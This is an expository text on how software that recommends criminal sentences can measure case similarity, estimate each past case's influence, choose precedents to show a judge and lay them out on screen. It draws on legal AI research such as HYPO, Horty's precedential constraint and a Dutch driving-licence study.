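The other option is to ask lawyers for the weights. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, who built early programs for legal argument, objected to this in 1988. *Understanding Similarity* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) lists their four reasons. Fixing weights early may rule out a useful line of argument, and a single number hides the reasons a lawyer needs to compare cases. The importance of a fact also depends on the other facts in the case. Legal experts also don't reason with numerical weights, and would distrust anyone who based an opinion purely on them.

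The psychologists Hahn and Chater reply that finding relevant cases and deciding the new case are separate steps. They agree that settling the weights in the second step would amount to deciding the case, but argue that a person or program can't find relevant cases at all without treating some facts as more important than others. They don't see lawyers' inability to state their weights as a strong objection, because people can't state them in other fields either, and models with weights still predict their similarity judgments well.

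This is a convincing defence of weights in general, but it does not help a designer choose a number for weapon status. In one of Hahn and Chater's examples, a man's cheque is some evidence that he meant to keep a contract, until it turns out that the chequebook was stolen. The weight of the cheque depends on another fact, and a table of fixed weights can't express this dependence. They accept that fixed weights are inadequate, and admit that where flexible ones should come from "needs much working out".

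The right weights also depend on which cases are in the collection, so adding cases can change them even if the existing records stay the same. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed that a feature shared by all the objects being compared does not help tell them apart. If every case in a collection involves an illegal weapon, "the weapon was illegal" should have no weight, but it would become useful once someone added cases about licensed hunters.

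Tversky's own formula, the contrast model of 1977, adds up the features two things share and subtracts those only one has. The two kinds of unshared feature can have different weights, so the case at hand may resemble a past case more than the past case resembles it. Suppose a past case has three facts, and the case at hand has the same three plus two more. Each shared fact adds 1, each fact found only in the case at hand subtracts 0.5, and each found only in the past case subtracts 0.1. The score is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. If the two cases swap roles, the score is 3 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.8. Dice, Jaccard and cosine always give the same result in both directions, which suits a simple display but not every legal comparison.

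### What "important" can mean

A field weight applies to a field, such as weapon status, and affects a past case only through the overlap. If the screen labels case A "important", the label must mean something other than field weight, probably case influence or legal authority.

If the system averages the past sentences, weighted by overlap, it can calculate each case's influence exactly. For the cases on the invented screen, the weighted average is (0.82 × 18 + 0.78 × 22 + 0.51 × 8) / (0.82 + 0.78 + 0.51) = 17.1 months, which the system rounds to 17. Recalculating the average with one case left out at a time shows how much each contributed.

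| Case removed | Overlap | Sentence | Recommendation without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 18 months | 16.47 months | −0.60 |
| B | 0.78 | 22 months | 14.17 months | −2.90 |
| C | 0.51 | 8 months | 19.95 months | +2.89 |

Case A has the most overlap but matters least, because its 18 months are close to the average and removing it changes little. Case C has much less overlap, but its sentence is so far from the others that it matters almost exactly as much as case B. A screen that presented a ranking by overlap as a ranking by importance would list the cases in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

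These figures also depend on whether the system replaces a deleted case. Suppose it always uses the three closest cases, and the next closest, case D, has an overlap of 0.49 and a sentence of 9 months. If somebody deletes case C, case D takes its place and the recommendation becomes 17.4 months. The influence of case C is then about 0.3 months, compared with almost 3 months in the earlier calculation, although the screen looks the same. Both figures are correct, but a designer who prints one of them should state whether it assumes that the deleted case is replaced.

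None of these figures reflects legal authority. Case C keeps its strong effect on the recommendation even if an appeal court has set its sentence aside. Software can store the level of the court and whether a higher court changed the decision, and show this information in a separate column. Combining authority with influence in one "importance" score would hide cases with little authority but a strong effect on the recommendation, which are the ones a judge should worry about.

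### Estimating influence in a trained model

Anyone can delete a case from an average and recalculate. Removing a case from a trained model is harder because training blends the effects of all past cases into the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To remove one properly, the developers would have to retrain the model without it. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) uses over 8,000 past judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to study models that predict from the facts which articles the court will find violated. Measuring the influence of every judgment would have required retraining the model for each one, which Valvoda and Cotterell ruled out as too slow.

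They used influence functions instead, a method that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to machine learning in 2017. Rather than removing a past case, it asks what would happen if the case counted very slightly more in training. The formula is:

influence = −∇ℓ(case at hand)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(past case)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case, and its gradient, ∇ℓ, describes how that error changes with each parameter. The gradient for the past case determines the direction in which that case would move the parameters. H describes how the error over all the training cases curves around the current parameters, which determines how far they would move. The gradient for the case at hand then converts that shift into a change in the model's error on that case. A negative result means that the past case helped the model reach the outcome in question. The right outcome of an undecided case is not yet known,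 so the software has to measure the error against the model's own prediction.

The same method can be applied to the invented screen, where the exact answer is known. It estimates changes of −0.36, −1.83 and +2.19 months for removing cases A, B and C, when the true changes are −0.60, −2.90 and +2.89. The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because the method extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change to complete removal without accounting for the weight the other two cases gain when the third is removed. With 8,000 cases of similar weight, this particular error almost disappears.

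The method makes other errors on neural networks because it assumes that training has found the best possible parameters and that removing one case would shift them only slightly, which often isn't true. Several studies that *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises. In practice, the calculation is closer to the effect of removing a case while holding the model near its original predictions than to the result of retraining. That effect may be reasonable to measure, but a label such as "without this case: 14 months" would misdescribe it.

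Random variation in training is a further problem. A network starts from random parameters and sees its training cases in random order, so two training runs on identical data give slightly different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this random variation with the variation from training on different subsets of the data. The random variation was 3.43 times as large for an image model, and 0.19 and 0.39 times as large for two language models. These tests changed large parts of the training data. The effect of a single case is usually much smaller, and so harder to distinguish from random variation.

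Researchers can average out the noise, but this takes many training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of how removing one training example would change a small network had a correlation near 0.9 with the results of actual retraining, but only after averaging over hundreds of random starts. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of 50 examples with 50 random starts, which took 2,550 training runs of a small language model. The same check would take 6,900 runs for all 137 Israeli judgments and about 400,000 for 8,000 judgments.

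A judge, however, wants to know about the model that produced her recommendation, not the average of many models that a court might have trained. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a method for this called MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025. If the developers fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, training involves no chance, and a program can trace exactly how a slight change in the weight of one case would have carried through training. The training also has to be "smooth" in a mathematical sense, which depends on how the developers set it up, so a court that wanted this kind of explanation would have to ask for it before the vendor trained the model. Even then, the method gives the exact effect of only a slight change, and removing the case entirely may have a different effect, as the invented screen showed.

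### Dividing the recommendation among the cases

Two other methods divide a prediction into contributions from individual cases. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes representer points, which express the prediction as a sum with one term for each training case. Each term combines the training case's influence on the model's last layer with its similarity to the case at hand, as measured at that layer. This is quick, and the result looks much like the weighted average on the invented screen. But the similarity is based on the network's internal features rather than named fields, and the method treats the earlier layers as fixed, although past cases shaped those too.

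Data Shapley uses a formula from game theory for sharing a joint profit fairly. It adds the cases one by one in every possible order and averages how much each case changes the result. Suppose the system recommends 16 months when it has no cases. If case A comes first, it raises the recommendation by 2 months. If it comes second, it lowers the recommendation by 2.05 months after case B but raises it by 6.17 after case C. Averaged over all six orders, case A contributes +1.6 months, case B +4.7 and case C −5.2. Added to the starting value, these contributions give the full recommendation of 17.1 months. The removal effects in the earlier table don't add up to a meaningful total, so Shapley values are better suited to a screen that presents a breakdown of the recommendation. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose the starting value.

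Three cases have six possible orders, but the number of orders grows very quickly as cases are added, and most models must be retrained for each new combination of cases. Models that average similar cases don't need retraining. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, found a fast, exact method for systems that take a weighted average of the closest cases, as the invented screen does. With 100,000 artificial cases and an average of the five closest, the method took 8.5 seconds per query. However, it values each case by how much it improves accuracy, which requires a known correct answer, so a court would have to adapt it for an undecided case.

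The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. Lyu and Peng ran sampling for as long as their exact method and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 10 test queries, agreement fell from 0.93 for 150 cases to 0.34 for 100,000. Sampling would probably be accurate enough for a collection the size of the Israeli one, but not for a national database. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) shows that the values also shrink towards zero as the number of contributors (here, cases) grows, so even a tiny error can be larger than the value itself.

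### Influential cases and the cases judges cite

Influence estimates may surprise a judge even when they are correct, because the cases that shaped a model need not look like the case at hand. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) estimated influence in three small general-purpose language models. By their measure of relevance, the ten most influential training examples explained an output worse than ten random ones, while examples found by a simple search for shared words explained it far better than either. They caution that this measure does not test whether the estimates are faithful. Influence estimates tend to favour outliers that affect many outputs at once. An example can also help a model by contrast, as when a light sentence in a case involving a dismantled gun might teach it how much a loaded gun adds to a sentence.

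Valvoda and Cotterell checked whether the past judgments that most influenced their models were the ones that judges of the European Court of Human Rights relied on. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was never above 0.013 for judgments that the court had cited. It reached 0.18 for the much wider group of past judgments that involved the same articles and also found a violation.

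The correlation for cited judgments may overstate the mismatch, because citations are rare and a rare event can't correlate strongly with a ranking of thousands of cases. If one pair of cases in a thousand involves a citation, even a model whose most influential cases were exactly the cited ones would reach a correlation of only about 0.05. Errors in the influence estimates would also lower the result. Rarity affects the wider group less, though, and its correlation of 0.18 is still weak.

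The models did worst with judgments that a court distinguishes, meaning it cites them but explains why their outcome does not fit the new case. For these judgments, the correlations were close to zero and sometimes negative. More accurate predictions did not come with higher correlations. The model that predicted outcomes best had an overall correlation with precedent of 0.085, compared with 0.137 for the model that predicted them worst.

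## Choosing which cases to show

A program can compute an overlap, and perhaps an influence, for every case in the collection, but a judge will read only a few of them. The rule for choosing those few matters as much as the formulas, because two rules applied to the same collection can give her opposite impressions of how clear her case is.

The rules are easier to compare on a yes-or-no question than on a number of months. Suppose the judge in the weapons case must choose between custody (a prison sentence the defendant has to serve) and something milder, such as a suspended sentence. The system finds the ten past cases with the highest overlap and recommends the outcome most of them had.

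| Past case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Custody? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Six defendants went to prison and four did not, so the system recommends custody. The screen has room for three cases.

### Five selection rules

The simplest rule is to show the nearest cases whatever their outcome. The judge would see cases 1, 2 and 3, and the "no" in case 2 would show her that courts have disagreed. But that is partly luck, because if cases 2 and 6 had swapped places, all three cases she saw would have ended in custody.

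Another rule shows only the nearest cases whose outcomes match the recommendation. This is common practice. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) describes case-based methods as explaining a decision by pointing to similar past cases with the same outcome. Here the judge would see cases 1, 3 and 6, with overlaps of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.81, all ending in custody. If all ten cases had ended in custody, she would see overlaps of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85 instead, so she could hardly tell a unanimous practice from a six-to-four split.

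The question is even closer than six to four, because the result depends on how many cases the program counts. If the designer had set it to use the five nearest cases instead of ten, the count would have been three to two against custody. A judge who is shown only the three agreeing cases sees unanimous support for the recommendation and doesn't know that it depends on this setting.

A designer can reserve one place for the nearest counter-case, which here is case 2. Its overlap is only 0.01 below that of the closest case, so the judge would see immediately that she has a real choice. But almost every collection contains some counter-case, so a settled question may look open. If nine of the ten cases had ended in custody, the screen would still show the tenth. Adding the count ("6 of 10" or "9 of 10") largely solves this. When the recommendation is a number of months, the designer must also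 decide what counts as the opposite outcome, such as a sentence at least six months shorter.

Choosing varied cases avoids showing the judge three versions of the same case. Suppose the police arrested two men in one raid, and their records are nearly identical. Their cases have overlaps of 0.88 and 0.87 with the case at hand and 0.98 with each other. A third case has an overlap of 0.80 with the case at hand and 0.60 with the first man's. After picking the first man's case, the program could subtract half of each remaining case's overlap with it. The second man's case then scores 0.87 − 0.49 = 0.38 and the third case 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the program picks the third case next. The judge learns more from it than from the second man's case, but she has to know that the program may skip nearer cases.

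Finally, the program can look for past cases that compel the result, meaning that deciding the new case differently would contradict them. Such a case can have low overlap with the new one, and finding it takes a different kind of comparison, which comes from research on legal argument.

### Factual, semi-factual and counterfactual examples

Researchers also classify examples by what they demonstrate. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) distinguishes three types, using the example of a driver fined for not stopping at a red light.

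A factual example is a past case with similar facts and the same outcome, such as another driver who went through a red light and was fined. A semi-factual example has the same outcome despite a difference that might have seemed important. For example, if a driver was fined for going through a red light on an empty road, then the empty road is no defence. A counterfactual example is a case where a small difference led to a different outcome, such as a driver who went through the same light because a police officer waved her on and was not fined.

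A system that shows only agreeing cases gives factual examples and perhaps, by chance, a semi-factual one. It could also search for semi-factual examples. If the defence stresses that the gun was unloaded, a past case in which the gun was unloaded and the defendant still received a prison sentence is more useful to the judge than a third case with a loaded gun.

Counterfactuals are harder to find among real cases. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, a system that has no specific contrast to explain typically uses the most similar precedent with the other outcome. But real cases rarely differ in just one fact. The defendant in case 2 may have had an older gun, a clean record and a job, and the judge can't tell from the outcome which of these kept him out of prison. A program can instead invent a case that changes only one fact, but no court has decided that case, so it shows how the system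 behaves, not how courts decide.

### Arguing from past cases: HYPO and CATO

Lawyers choose cases to support a position and to answer the other side. From the mid-1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that does the same for US trade secret disputes. It describes each case by its factors. Prakken (2025) sets out its procedure in a conference lecture, *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*. One side cites a past case it wants the court to follow. The other side distinguishes that case by pointing out differences from the current one, and cites counter-cases. The first side then distinguishes those.

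*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) has an example that shows how this works. The case names come from *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021). In each case, the plaintiff is a company that claims the defendant misused its secret.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
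| Deceived | security measures; defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere | plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere | defendant |
| Bribed | security measures; defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff told outsiders; product can be reverse-engineered | undecided |

The plaintiff in Bribed cites Deceived because in both cases the company took security measures, and telling outsiders the secret does not by itself defeat its claim. The defendant replies that he did not deceive anyone, and that in Deceived the secret could not have been discovered by taking the product apart. He also cites NoMeasures, which shares two factors with Bribed, as Deceived does. The plaintiff answers that the company in NoMeasures did nothing to protect its secret.

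An overlap score would have ranked the defendant's precedent, NoMeasures, above Deceived. NoMeasures and Bribed share two of five distinct factors, for a Jaccard score of 0.40, while Deceived and Bribed share two of six, for a score of 0.33. If the screen had room for only one case, the judge would see NoMeasures, although the plaintiff has a good answer to it.

CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s, added ways to downplay a difference. It has 13 factors for each side, arranged under more general concepts. The plaintiff can downplay a difference by substitution. Bribery and deception are both improper ways of getting a secret, so she can argue that the bribe takes the place of the missing deception. Likewise, a product that anyone can take apart is much the same as information available elsewhere. She can also argue that a point in her favour cancels a new point against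 her, such as that the bribe makes up for the risk of reverse engineering. In CATO, both moves require the two factors to fall under a common concept, and Bench-Capon notes that the argument is more persuasive the closer this concept is to the factors.

HYPO is more useful to a judge than a list of neighbours because each case comes with a reason for showing it and a reply to it. But HYPO only generates arguments, by citing and distinguishing cases, and these don't settle who should win Bribed.

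### When a past decision compels the result

The philosopher John Horty asked from 2011 onwards when past cases leave a court no choice. His answer, known as precedential constraint, is a form of a fortiori reasoning ("all the more so"). A past decision compels the same result in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that result on every point. For factors, the condition is:

pro(past case) ⊆ pro(new case) and con(new case) ⊆ con(past case)

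Here "pro" stands for the factors that favour the past case's outcome and "con" for those against it. The new case must have every pro factor of the past case, and it may not have any con factor that the past case lacked. Deceived meets neither condition, since Bribed lacks the deception and adds the reverse engineering. NoMeasures also doesn't compel a win for the defendant, so the court in Bribed is free to decide either way.

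Many facts vary by degree, and researchers call a field with ordered values a dimension. The new case must then be at least as strong as the past case on every dimension. Suppose the result in question is custody and a collection of weapons cases contains two past cases, P and Q. For the gun's condition, the overlap score uses the five severity grades from the previous section, and each grade of difference lowers the score by a quarter of a point. The other fields score 1 if the entries match and 0 if they don't.

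| | Case at hand | Case P | Case Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | pistol | pistol | pistol |
| Condition | loaded | unloaded, ammunition kept apart | bullet in the barrel |
| Place | in public | at home | in public |
| Previous convictions | two | none | two |
| Outcome | undecided | custody | custody |
| Overlap with the case at hand | | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Compels custody? | | yes | no |

Case P supports a prison sentence even though it looks like a poor match, because every difference makes the case at hand worse for the defendant. If a man with no record went to prison for an unloaded pistol at home, a man with two convictions who carried a loaded one in public can hardly avoid it. Case Q is almost identical to the case at hand but slightly more serious. The court there may have chosen prison because of the bullet in the barrel, so a later court can impose a milder sentence without contradicting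 it.

One case can constrain another without the reverse being true, even though their overlap is the same in both directions. If a court had already imposed custody in the case at hand and case P were still undecided, their overlap would still be 0.38, but the decision would not constrain case P. Constraint also depends on the past case's outcome. If case Q had ended without custody, it would compel a milder sentence in the case at hand, because the current defendant did something less serious than the defendant in case Q.

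A designer who sorts by overlap and shows one case would therefore show case Q and leave out case P, the only one from which an argument follows. But "compels" here means just that another outcome would be inconsistent with the past decision, based on the recorded fields alone. A German judge is free to disagree with case P, and any judge may know something that the fields don't cover. Bench-Capon also cautions that actual courts may not follow this formal notion.

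Horty's second version takes account of the court's reasons. In the version above, known as the result model, the past case shows only that all the winner's factors together outweighed the loser's. In the second, the reason model, the factors the court relied on were enough by themselves. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with a dispute between a bar owner named Mason and the Jack Daniel distillery over a recipe called Lynchburg Lemonade. The drink's uniqueness favoured Mason, but the judgment does not mention it when discussing how easily others could copy the drink. In the reason model, Mason's security measures were therefore enough to outweigh the ease of copying, and later plaintiffs can rely on the decision without having a unique product. This version lets each past case apply to more new cases, but somebody has to read each judgment to identify the court's reasons.

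### Explaining a learned model by an argument

Prakken and Ratsma use these ideas to explain the output of a model whose inner workings are hidden. Their method needs only the model's training cases, its output for the new case, and the direction in which each field affects the outcome. It treats the training cases as precedents and simulates a debate over the output.

The debate opens with a past case that had the predicted outcome and differs as little as possible from the new case in ways that weaken the prediction. An imagined opponent then raises every such difference and cites counter-cases. The defender must downplay each objection. In an example from Prakken, a telephone company's model predicts that a customer, John, will stay. The defender cites Maria, who stayed and who, like John, had recently visited the company's website. The opponent objects that Maria also downloaded software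 and that John ignored the last mailing. The defender replies that John downloaded a brochure, which also shows interest, and that he contacted the help desk.

If some past case compels the predicted outcome, the judge can look at that case. If the past cases compel neither outcome, the debate shows which assumptions she would have to make to accept the prediction, for instance that a brochure is as good as a software download. If they compel the opposite outcome, accepting the prediction means contradicting a past decision.

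This could give a judge something definite to disagree with. However, the defender can always win if there is a usable past case and the rules allow some reply to each objection, and one permitted reply is that the difference does not matter. The method can therefore defend a wrong output as well as a right one, so a judge should look at how the defender won. Bench-Capon objects that the debate also leaves the judge to work out which replies are good. In the trade secrets example, the method offers both a substitution and a cancellation against each difference, although the substitutions are clearly better. He would arrange the arguments by legal issue. The difference between a bribe and a deception would then not come up, since nobody disputes that the defendant in Bribed used improper means.

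Prakken and Ratsma state that their method gives a post hoc explanation, which shows how one could justify the model's output but not how the model reached it. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* that such a justification can easily become a rationalisation if it doesn't reflect the model's real reasons.

### What the experiments found

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three data sets: 7,032 telephone customers who stayed or left, 8,124 descriptions of edible or poisonous mushrooms, and 500 applicants to a master's programme. None of the data came from courts, and no people judged the explanations. A program worked out the direction of each field from its correlation with the outcome. The tests used each case in turn as the new case, with all the others as precedents.

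On average, 82 mushrooms, 77 customers or 106 applicants tied for best precedent, so the choice of which one to show would be more or less arbitrary. So many tied because, under the original definition of "best", one past case beats another only if the other has all the same differences from the current case and more. A case that differs in one field therefore doesn't beat a case that differs in five other fields. Van Woerkom and colleagues proposed counting the fields with relevant differences and breaking ties by the number of identical values. This reduced the average number of tied cases to between two and six, although they call their rule somewhat ad hoc.

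Debates were also rarer than one might expect from the method's design. More than 90 per cent of cases in the full data sets had at least one past case that compelled the correct outcome, so there was nothing to distinguish or downplay. This is likely in large collections because they usually contain a weaker case with the same outcome.

If compelling cases appeared mainly with correct predictions, a judge could take one as a sign that the prediction is correct. Prakken and Ratsma checked whether they do, using predictions from separately trained models.

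| Data | Correct predictions with a compelling past case | Wrong predictions with a compelling past case |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| 500 telephone customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| All telephone customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |

With the complete customer data, nearly every wrong prediction had a compelling case to support it. Many of these customers must have had compelling cases on both sides. A judge who saw only the one supporting the recommendation would think the matter was settled. This is worse than showing the three agreeing neighbours, because telling a judge that a past decision compels the result is a stronger claim than telling them that a past case is similar.

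### Fitness to drive in the Netherlands

Nouwens and colleagues compared similarity and precedential constraint on real administrative decisions from the CBR, the Dutch driving licence office, which decides whether applicants are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the rest. The office was reluctant to use machine learning because it is hard to explain, and wanted to know whether past cases could support its experts. The study therefore tried to reproduce the decisions of medical experts applying administrative law, not those of judges.

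The collection had 30,584 cases with 123 ordered dimensions, such as eyesight. A program derived the direction of each dimension from correlations, and an expert from the office corrected the results. The researchers then tested four ways of predicting the decision in 7,630 cases.

| Method | Agreement with the experts' decisions |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the most similar past case | 91.8% |
| Compelled outcome if there is exactly one, otherwise the most similar case | 91.2% |
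| Compelled outcome if there is exactly one, otherwise "fit" | 69.6% |
| Compelled outcome if there is exactly one, otherwise "unfit" | 63.9% |

Nouwens and colleagues call the combined method the most accurate in their abstract, but similarity alone did slightly better in their results. We can learn little about constraint from the two low figures, because past cases compelled exactly one outcome in only 2,926 of the test cases, and a fixed guess decided all the others.

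The printed results allow a fairer comparison on those 2,926 cases. The compelled outcome matched the expert's decision in 2,742 of them, or 93.7 per cent. The combined method differs from similarity alone only in these cases, and it made 43 more mistakes overall. The most similar past case must therefore have matched the expert's decision in about 95.2 per cent of them, slightly more often than the compelled outcome did.

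The nearest neighbour is still not necessarily the better case to show, because a compelling case gives the expert an argument she can check point by point, which high overlap does not. Nouwens and colleagues add that accuracy is evidence of sound reasoning only if the program uses the same knowledge as the experts and reasons as they do, and if the experts agree with one another, which they did not. In informal talks, the office's staff particularly valued seeing inconsistent decisions and changes in practice over time. The researchers did not test whether the tool improved anyone's decisions.

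### Collections that contradict themselves

Two past decisions conflict when the case with the weaker claim to an outcome got it and the case with the stronger claim did not. In the Dutch study, only 54.5 per cent of the 15,843 cases suitable for this check were free of such conflicts. The share of cases in conflict grows with the number of cases. Prakken and Ratsma found that 84 per cent were free of conflict in a set of 500 telephone customers, but only 48 per cent in the full set of 7,032.

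A few unusual decisions can cause most of the conflicts between past cases. Suppose a court spares a man prison for carrying a loaded submachine gun because he is dying, but the records have no field for illness. Going by the recorded facts alone, anyone with a less dangerous weapon and no worse a record should also be spared prison, so the decision conflicts with every case where such a person was imprisoned. In the data on applicants, about 20 per cent of cases conflicted with another case, but removing 3.2 per cent of the cases was enough to eliminate every conflict.

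Deleting the odd cases may remove the counter-cases that a judge should see. *Learning Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) compared three ways of handling cases with the same description but different outcomes, using US data about whether defendants reoffended within two years. The program kept all the cases, removed the conflicting ones or gave the whole group the majority outcome. Average accuracy for one version of the method was 49 per cent with all cases kept, 57 per cent after removal and 64 per cent with the majority outcome. The majority rule is the best of these for prediction, but it would display a group of six prison sentences and four suspended ones as ten prison sentences, and no selection rule could then find a counter-case among them.

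Two other approaches keep the conflicts visible. Prakken describes a measure from work by Joeri Peters and colleagues called "authoritativeness", though it measures agreement among decisions rather than legal authority. For a past case that ended in custody, it is the share of all cases at least as grave that ended in custody. If 18 of 20 such cases did, the value is 0.9, and a judge could see that the case is in line with general practice.

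The alternative is to rank the cases. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) describes how a program could draw conclusions from a collection of cases that is both inconsistent and incomplete. The program looks for the most similar past cases, counting shared legal conclusions, such as a duty to pay, as well as shared facts. If equally similar cases support opposite conclusions, a ranking decides, for example by putting a supreme court above an appeal court and an appeal court above a court of first instance. Suppose cases 1 and 2 among the ten neighbours were equally similar to the new case. If case 2 came from a higher court, the program would follow it and reject custody. If both came from courts of the same rank, it would leave the question open. The paper is a formal proposal with a small artificial example, so nobody knows how often real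 collections would leave questions open. Even so, telling a judge that the question is undecided would be more useful than showing three cases that agree.

### Who writes the factors?

All these argument models need someone to decide which facts count, which side each one favours, and whether each past case has them. Paulino-Passos and Toni think that relying on hand-made features limits where such methods can be used. In the Dutch study, the office already kept structured records, but an expert still had to check the ordering of each dimension, and some orderings turned out to be wrong anyway. The program could not apply constraint to another 14,741 cases because they contained free text, which has no natural order.

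One option is to learn the descriptions from data. Paulino-Passos and Toni trained decision trees and used the trees' questions as the features for comparing cases. On the US data, their method used far smaller models and reached about 66 per cent accuracy, against 67 to 68 per cent for ordinary decision trees. This helps with choosing cut-offs, but it doesn't turn a judgment into fields, because the data were already in a table.

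Learning directions from correlations has a different problem, because correlations reflect what courts did rather than what the law allows. Race helped predict the bail decisions of many Texas magistrates, so a program that learned from those decisions could treat race as a factor for or against release and cite past cases in support. In a program for courts, a lawyer would have to approve every direction, as the expert in the Dutch study did.

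Language models could fill in the factors instead, and Prakken mentions initial work on this by Ashley and his students since 2023. The models would have to be accurate, because constraint is more sensitive to errors than overlap is. For example, the language models in the Israeli study extracted the weapon's condition poorly. Suppose a model reads "loaded" in the case at hand as "dismantled". Case P then no longer compels custody, since a dismantled pistol is less serious than an unloaded one, but its overlap rises from 0.38 to 0.44. The judge would see a slightly better match without the argument that case P compels custody.

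Better extraction would not remove every limit. Prakken and Ratsma point out that their model treats factors as independent, so, like a table of fixed weights, it can't represent a factor that matters only when another is present. It also can't handle a field whose high and low values both favor the same outcome. For example, a court may be more lenient with an eighteen-year-old or an eighty-year-old defendant than with anyone in between.

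## Drawing the comparison on the screen

Once a program has chosen the cases, someone has to decide how to lay them out. The layout affects which comparisons the judge can make at a glance, even though it adds no information.

### A ranked list and a table of fields

The invented screen from the first section lists cases A, B and C in order of overlap, with a sentence next to each. The judge can read it quickly and see which judgment to open first. But she can't tell why a case ranks where it does, or whether the past offence was more or less serious than the one in front of her.

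Suppose the records behind the three figures have five fields. A field adds its full weight to the overlap if the two entries match and nothing if they differ. Entries that differ from the case at hand are in bold.

| Field (weight) | Case at hand | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon (0.27) | pistol | pistol | pistol | **gas pistol** |
| Condition (0.22) | loaded | loaded | **bullet in the barrel** | **dismantled** |
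| Place (0.20) | in public | in public | in public | in public |
| Previous convictions (0.18) | two | **four** | two | two |
| How obtained (0.13) | bought | bought | bought | bought |
| Overlap | | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Sentence | 17 months recommended | 18 months | 22 months | 8 months |

The table shows the judge why the men in cases A and B should have got longer sentences than the current defendant. The man in case A had twice as many convictions, and the man in case B had a bullet in the barrel. From the sentences on the list alone, she might conclude that 17 months is too low. Once she sees these differences, she may even find it rather high, since it is only one month less than the sentence in case A.

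If the man in case A had no previous convictions instead of four, the overlap would still be 0.82 and the ranked list would look exactly the same, because the overlap depends on whether two entries differ and not on which one is worse. But a man with a clean record would then have got 18 months for the same offence, which would make 17 months for a man with two convictions look lenient.

The table has limits too. It leaves out facts that have no field, such as a threat to a neighbour in case B. Five fields fit on a screen, but the Dutch driving licence data have 123 dimensions, so a designer would have to hide most of them. The best compromise is probably to show only the fields that differ, with a count of those that match.

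### Two texts with matching passages

A designer can also show the judgments themselves on the screen and mark the passages that correspond. *LegalVis* (Resck, Ponciano and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of this kind for decisions of the Brazilian Supreme Court. Since a constitutional amendment in 2004, the court has been able to issue binding precedents, which are short statements of law that lower courts and the executive must follow. It had issued 58 by 2020, according to Resck and colleagues. LegalVis compares each decision with one of these statements rather than with another case, but the same display would work for two judgments.

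The tool has three linked views. The first is a timeline with a bar for each month in which decisions cited a precedent, blue for explicit citations and orange for those a model inferred. Clicking a bar opens the second view, which shows each decision as a row of blocks, one per paragraph. Longer blocks represent longer paragraphs, and darker blocks represent paragraphs closer to the wording of the precedent. The third view shows the full decision, and the user can place any paragraph next to the precedent and highlight the words they share.

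In one example, the tool linked an appeal from February 2013 to binding precedent 37, which the court did not issue until October 2014. The highlighted words explain the link, because the appeal quotes an older precedent that the court later turned into number 37. Another appeal, from 2004, concerns the ban on using the minimum wage to index other amounts, as binding precedent 4 does, but it uses different words, so highlighting shared words would not have helped. For inferred citations like this one, the tool also uses LIME to highlight the sentences that most affected the model's output.

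Resck and colleagues asked six people to try the tool: two attorneys, two researchers, a legal assistant and a trainee, but no judges. All six found it useful, although one thought that a few inferred citations had little to do with the precedent. When participants were asked to find an inferred citation and name the relevant passage, four of the five valid answers agreed with LIME. This is weak support for the highlighting, since the participants could see it while they looked for the passage.

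*An interpretable similar case matching framework for legal applications* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses three models to link passages between two cases. The first picks out the important sentences in each case, such as the main point in dispute and the essential facts. The second uses these sentences to label the pair of cases "match", "partial match" or "not match". The third compares each sentence in one case with each sentence in the other, and links two sentences if it gives them a probability above 0.5 of being equivalent. If the second model finds a match but the third links no sentences, the program changes the label to "not match".

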